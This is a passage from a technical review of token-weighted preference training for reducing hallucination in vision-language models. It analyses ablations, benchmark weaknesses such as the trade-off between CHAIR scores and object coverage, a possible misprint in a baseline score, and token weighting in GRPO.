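| Chosen only | 84.5 | 56.3 | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Rejected only | 84.8 | 53.1 | 21.7 | 14.1 |
| Both | 85.0 | 51.0 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| Both, reversed | 80.7 | 64.6 | – | – |

On AMBER, it hardly matters whether TPO applies its token rewards to the chosen or the rejected responses. Either alone gives more than four-fifths of the gain from using both. On MMHal-Bench, applying them only to the rejected responses did better than applying them only to the chosen ones, but by just three answers.

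The two sides may be so alike because of how the pairs were constructed. If TPO teaches the model to rely more on the image for "sofa" in the chosen answer of an edited pair, its sensitivity in the rejected answer also rises, because the prediction is the same. The experiment can't really separate the two sides on pairs like these.

The shape of the reward could explain the small advantage of the rejected side. At the average sensitivities that Gu and colleagues measured before training, the formula pushes sensitivity up about 1.5 times as strongly in a rejected answer as in a chosen one for most words, and about 2.1 times for nouns and adjectives. The rejected-only version may simply apply the same effect more strongly. Giving the chosen side a larger coefficient would test this.

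Reversing TPO's rewards made the results worse than plain DPO on both tests, even though the reversed version has the same extra loss term and uses the same noisy images. TPO's benefit therefore depends on the direction of the rewards, not merely on adding a term to the loss. This doesn't show that the rewards have to target particular words, since TPO raised the sensitivity of all kinds of words by similar amounts.

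UE-DPO has a much clearer asymmetry. With the human corrections, weighting the chosen side alone reduced the hallucination rate by 5.8 points, slightly more than the full method did. Weighting the rejected side alone reduced it by 1.2, which is less than one standard error. The two one-sided versions differ by 4.6 points, or about 2.6 standard errors.

This doesn't contradict TPO's results, because TPO adds a reward to rejected answers, while UE-DPO removes some of their penalty. In edited pairs, the shared text largely cancels out anyway, so UE-DPO has little left to protect from the penalty.

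On that account, protection should help more with independently written answers, where nothing cancels after the first difference. The model writes each answer in RLAIF-V's pairs separately, yet weighting only the rejected side gave a rate of 14.1%, slightly worse than plain DPO's 13.4%. The gap is about seven descriptions out of 1,004 and could be chance, but the theory predicts the strongest benefit for such pairs, and none appeared. UE-DPO may be protecting the wrong words, or penalising true ones may do less harm than its designers suppose.

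Stronger training on the whole pair, which could account for part of UE-DPO's advantage, doesn't explain the asymmetry well. In the earlier example with ten weighted tokens on each side, either side alone lowers the starting margin by 0.45 and raises every gradient in the pair by about 22%. If that were the whole story, the two sides should help about equally. (The example assumes that the weighted tokens have the same probability on both sides. The visually sensitive words in a rejected answer may be more probable than that, which would make the effect smaller there.)

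Extra weight on the chosen side may also help because it resembles ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected answers. This would help even if the weight fell on the wrong words. Adding a small fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers to plain DPO would show how much of the 5.8 points this effect explains.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues always used Mask-DPO's two masks together, so their results can't show how much each one contributes, but their figures suggest that the chosen-side mask excludes many false sentences. When they took the best of 32 answers from the untrained model on the test questions, 76% of the sentences were true. If the training questions were similar, about a quarter of the sentences in the chosen answers were false, and plain DPO would have reinforced them. About half of the model's sentences were true overall, so the rejected answers, which were the worst of 32, probably contained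 more false sentences than true ones.

Compared with plain DPO, the masks led to about 101 more true sentences and 45 fewer false ones over the 177 test questions, according to the checker that also supplied the training labels. FactScore, the independent checker, showed a much smaller change, with 0.19 more correct facts and 0.39 fewer false ones per answer, out of about 25 facts. The masks therefore seem to help, but the size of the measured benefit depends heavily on the checker.

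### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would train the same starting model separately with each of five losses: plain DPO, weights on the chosen side, weights on the rejected side, weights on both, and the same weights shuffled at random among the tokens of each answer. Shuffling keeps the amount of weight and changes only its placement. If the shuffled version did as well as the other weighted versions, the gain would come from stronger training or more emphasis on the chosen answer, rather than from finding the tokens responsible for the hallucination.

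Each loss would need several random seeds and its own learning rate, chosen on questions that don't appear in the final test. The experiment should also use two equal-sized sets of pairs, one with edited answers and one with independently written answers. The placement of token weights should matter more for the independent pairs.

This experiment would take a modest amount of compute by the standards of the field. A TPO run on 5,000 pairs took just under two hours on eight A100 GPUs. Five losses, two datasets and five seeds make 50 runs, or about 100 hours on the same machine, plus the search for learning rates. AMBER's 1,004 descriptions are enough to detect a difference of five points. A test like MMHal-Bench, where about half of the answers contain a hallucination, would need roughly 1,500 questions instead of 96 to detect the same difference, or fewer if the researchers also reported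 how often the models disagreed.

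## What lower hallucination scores do and do not show

A hallucination rate can fall because a model uses the image better or because it has become more cautious. A model that names fewer objects, or answers "no" when it is unsure, makes fewer false statements even if it uses the image no better. Some users would welcome that caution, but token weights are meant to improve how the model uses the image.

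### How a shorter description gets a better score

Suppose the sofa photograph contains ten labelled objects, and a model describes it in four sentences that name two objects each. The first two sentences are correct, and each of the last two includes one invented object. The table compares this description with two edited versions, one cut off after the second sentence and one with real objects in place of the invented ones. Coverage is the share of the ten objects that the description names. F1 combines coverage with the share of named objects that are real.

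| Description | Real objects | Invented objects | CHAIR | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | 25% | 60% | 67% |
| Cut off | 4 | 0 | 0% | 40% | 57% |
| Corrected | 8 | 0 | 0% | 80% | 89% |

The last two descriptions both get a perfect CHAIR score, although one is just the first half of the original. Their F1 scores differ, which is why *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting F1 alongside CHAIR.

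The share of descriptions with any hallucination depends even more on length. If each named object has an independent chance $c$ of being false, a description that names $n$ objects contains at least one false object with probability

$$h=1-(1-c)^n$$

If each object independently has a $c=5\%$ chance of being hallucinated, the probability of at least one hallucination is 40% for an answer that mentions ten objects and 23% for one that mentions five, though the model is no more reliable about any single object. Stopping early probably lowers real models' hallucination scores even more, since their errors cluster in the later parts of an answer. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) also found that hallucination was more pronounced in longer captions.

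### How much coverage preference training costs

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) compared four preference-trained models with a model without preference training. All four had lower CHAIR scores, but they named only 65.1% to 76.2% of the real objects, compared with 80.5% for the model without preference training. Stopping that model's captions earlier reproduced much of the improvement in CHAIR.

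Some of the improvement was real, however. The researchers restored missing objects to the captions until three of the models (RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR) came within one point of the untrained model's coverage. Their hallucination rates rose but remained 5.2, 1.9 and 1.1 points lower than the untrained model's, respectively.

Comparing captions of equal length wouldn't have revealed the lost coverage. At the same coverage, the trained models' captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the cut-off captions, so they used more words per real object.

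None of those three models uses token weights. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni et al., 2025) compares a wider range of methods on AMBER. The paper's own method, CHAIR-DPO, has the model write two answers, calculates a CHAIR score for each with an object detector, and uses plain DPO to favour the answer with the lower score. The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

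| Training | Answers with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 51.7 |
| HALVA | 32.2 | 53.0 |
| MFPO | 22.5 | 55.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta=0.5$ | 18.4 | 48.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta=0.2$ | 14.7 | 46.6 |
| REVERSE | 10.2 | 26.9 |

REVERSE has the lowest hallucination rate, but it covers only about half as many objects as the untrained model. CHAIR-DPO loses more coverage when a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further from the reference model. Its selection rule encourages this because it ranks an answer with two real objects and no invented ones above one with nine real objects and one invented one.

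MFPO, which adds a preference between images to the loss, improved both hallucination and coverage, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. HALVA is closest to the methods that assign credit within an answer, because it penalises only the hallucinated phrases. It kept its coverage but barely reduced hallucination, so it offers little evidence that precise penalties solve the problem.

The papers on TPO and UE-DPO report neither coverage nor answer length, but the formula above roughly estimates $n$ from the two AMBER rates they usually report, the share of false objects ($c$) and the share of answers with a hallucination ($h$). For REVERSE, the estimate falls from 5.5 objects to 2.6, about as steeply as its measured coverage. For UE-DPO, the estimate rises from 5.3 to 6.5 on LLaVA-1.5-7B but falls from 7.0 to 5.2 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

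On that estimate, naming fewer objects would by itself have lowered the Qwen model's hallucination rate from 44.4% to about 35%. The actual rate after training was 14.7%, so most of the drop must have another cause. The estimate assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Zhang and colleagues could replace the estimate by publishing the model's Cover score on AMBER.

RLHF-V's helpfulness results are mixed. Its informativeness score rose from 33.4 to 40.0 on MMHal-Bench, where most questions need only a short answer, but its LLaVA Bench scores for detailed description and complex reasoning fell. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model became more trustworthy without becoming less helpful. That seems fair for short answers but less so for long descriptions.

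Methods that change how a model picks its words without training it face the same trade-off between hallucination and coverage. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) compared six of them on three models, and none had both the least hallucination and the highest coverage. In *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026), most of the existing methods tested lowered AMBER coverage, though the paper's own method kept it slightly above the original model's 51.0%.

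### Answering "no" more often

Yes/no questions remove the effect of answer length, but a cautious model can still answer "no" too often. After UE-DPO training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's reported accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1%, while its F1 rose from 86.0 to 89.5. Zhang and colleagues explain that F1 focuses on the questions whose right answer is "no", while accuracy covers all of them. They say the trained model became more cautious and gave fewer "yes" answers, including fewer correct ones.

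The untrained model's scores don't fit the others, however. Let $a$ be the accuracy and $F$ the F1 score, both as fractions, with F1 measuring how well a model identifies the "no" questions. Correct "no" answers then make up this share of all answers:

$$C=\frac{F\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F)}$$

For the untrained model, $C$ is 0.307. Even if all of its errors (10% of answers) were on "no" questions, such questions could make up at most 40.7% of the test. For the trained model, $C$ is 0.635, so "no" questions must make up at least 63.5%, and the two figures can't describe the same test.

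The conflict disappears if the paper swapped the untrained model's two scores, and the correct figures are 86.0% for accuracy and 90.0 for F1. Gu and colleagues report almost the same figures, 86.5% and 90.0, for the related Qwen2-VL-7B. If the scores were swapped, UE-DPO slightly lowered both, and the apparent large fall in accuracy comes from the misprint.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are better evidence of caution. Together, the scores in the TPO and UE-DPO papers imply that "no" is the right answer to between 63.5% and 67.7% of the questions. The estimates below assume 66% and are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. The last two columns show the error rate for each kind of question.

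| Training | F1 | All "no" answers (%) | Says "yes" when "no" is right (%) | Says "no" when "yes" is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 44 | 38 | 9 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 60 | 22 | 24 |
| TPO | 85.0 | 72 | 11 | 39 |
| UE-DPO | 85.7 | 80 | 5 | 52 |

The untrained model said "yes" too often, so some shift towards "no" was an improvement, and accuracy rose from 71.7% to about 79% with either TPO or UE-DPO. But the model trained with UE-DPO rejects about half of the true statements it is asked about, and the one trained with TPO rejects about two in five. (These are calculations from rounded scores. The papers don't report the two kinds of error separately.)

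F1 hardly penalises a readiness to answer "no". A model that answered "no" to every question, without using the images, would score $2\times0.66/1.66\approx79.5\%$, which is better than the untrained LLaVA. TPO's clearest advantage over plain DPO was in AMBER's F1, and the table suggests that part of it came from a greater readiness to say "no". TPO also had higher accuracy than DPO, but only by 1.8 points.

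### What the benchmarks miss

MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably detect hallucinations in the answers because the benchmark's written information about each image is incomplete. They had people judge the answers instead. The TPO and UE-DPO experiments went back to GPT-4, which rates each answer from 0 to 6, and counted any rating below 3 as a hallucination.

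People found hallucinations in 52.1% of LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers, and GPT-4 found them in 53.1% in Gu and colleagues' test, a difference of one answer. Such similar totals could still hide opposite mistakes if GPT-4 flagged some true details and missed some false ones. A judge that flags true details because the reference text doesn't mention them also favors models that leave details out.

Gu and colleagues also manually compared the model's answers about ten real-world images before and after TPO training. The trained model did better on four, worse on two and equally well on four. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the six images without a tie would occur about two times in three, so this check provides almost no evidence either way.

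CHAIR and the tests built on it count only objects from a fixed list, and a model can improve much more on them than it does overall. In relative terms, RLHF-V reduced object hallucination on Object HalBench by 76%, but reduced hallucination of all kinds combined on MHumanEval by only 26%. The two tests use different questions, which may explain some of this wide gap. CHAIR-DPO's results raise a further concern, because its training labels are based on the same 80 COCO object types as two of its three tests.

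Fewer object hallucinations can coincide with lower accuracy on other tests. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) retested existing models in *HII-DPO* and found that RLAIF-V lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 7.8%. The model's accuracy on HallusionBench, which includes charts and edited images, fell from 46.9% to 35.4%.

They also built a harder test of object hallucination by masking out objects in photographs, such as the sink in a bathroom. They kept only the roughly 800 images for which several models still tended to mention the missing object. After SENTINEL training, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in only 5.5% of its Object HalBench answers, but it named the missing object in 38.8% of its descriptions of the masked images, down from 68.6% before training. For the 13B model, HSA-DPO reduced this rate from 67.9% to 28.2%.

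SENTINEL and HSA-DPO help when a scene strongly suggests an object that isn't there, but their scores on ordinary photographs make the problem look nearly solved. The masked images make it look worse than it is, because the researchers chose difficult ones. This selection also makes training look more effective than it is, since almost any change to a model should help somewhat on images selected because the original model got them wrong.

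Another experiment in *HII-DPO* shows how coarse credit assignment might make a model cautious. Yang and colleagues added training pairs to SENTINEL that contrasted the original photograph with a masked copy while keeping the caption the same. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell to 1.5%, but scores on four general tests also fell, by between 0.4 and 1.4 points. They point out that most of the caption is still true of the masked photograph, yet the loss lowers the probability of the whole caption. They argue that this makes the model briefer and more reluctant to describe details.

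### Whether the gains carry over to newer models

After TPO training, Qwen2-VL-7B's F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions was almost unchanged (90.0 before, 89.9 after), but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 29.0% to 18.8%, a difference of about ten answers. By the same calculation as for LLaVA, Qwen already answered "no" to about 69% of the AMBER questions before training, so it had no strong tendency to say "yes" for TPO to correct. This may be why its F1 didn't improve.

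The improvement on MMHal-Bench doesn't seem to come only from more cautious answers. GPT-4 rated the answers 4.2 on average, up from 3.5. Moving ten answers from the lowest rating to the highest would raise the average by only about 0.6, so some of the other answers probably improved too. Scores on four general tests stayed the same or rose slightly. The MMHal-Bench result is the best sign that TPO can help a stronger model, though it depends on one small test and an unreliable judge.

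UE-DPO similarly led to much less hallucination in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's descriptions but, if the paper did swap the two baseline scores, no gain on yes/no questions. Both Qwen models are small, and newer versions have since replaced them. There appears to be no public test of TPO, UE-DPO or a similar method on a leading commercial model, and outside researchers couldn't run one because training with these methods requires access to the model's parameters. The published tests of TPO and UE-DPO also use still images and mostly short answers, which leaves video and long reasoning untested.

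### Weighting tokens in online reinforcement learning

For reasoning about images, many researchers now use online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it writes during training instead of from a fixed set of pairs. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and a checker scores each final answer. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the scores. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training again fails to separate correct steps from mistakes. If a model counts the animals on the sofa correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake, training penalises the correct count too.

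Several groups have therefore scaled each token's advantage by how much the token depends on the image. *Not All Tokens See Equally* measures this dependence with the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the image:

$$S_t=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid v,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

A shift common to all logits can inflate TPO's visual sensitivity but doesn't affect this measure. The paper reports that $S_t$ correlates strongly with factual accuracy, a kind of evidence the TPO and UE-DPO papers don't provide. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* goes further and updates the model only on the most image-dependent tokens. It also gives more credit to answers that depend more on the image overall, and it reports gains on eight benchmarks with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

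Training only on image-dependent tokens may not be enough for reasoning. According to *Bridging Perception and Reasoning*, this does poorly because it leaves out tokens where the next reasoning step is uncertain. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) accordingly combines image dependence with entropy, which is high for those tokens.

*Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) weights tokens that describe the image by how much they depend on the image, and reasoning tokens by how much they depend on the model's own description. If the final answer is wrong, reasoning that follows from the description gets a smaller penalty. In the sofa example, "so there are three animals" would be judged by whether it follows from "two dogs and a cat". The tests include Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model than those in the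 TPO and UE-DPO experiments.

Token weights may also help these methods more than they help DPO on edited pairs, because the answers in a group share little text whose effects on training could cancel out. But the studies mainly measure whether final answers are correct, not whether each statement about the image is true. A model that mistakes the cat for a third dog can still answer "three" when asked how many animals are on the sofa, and training would then reward the mistake along with the answer.
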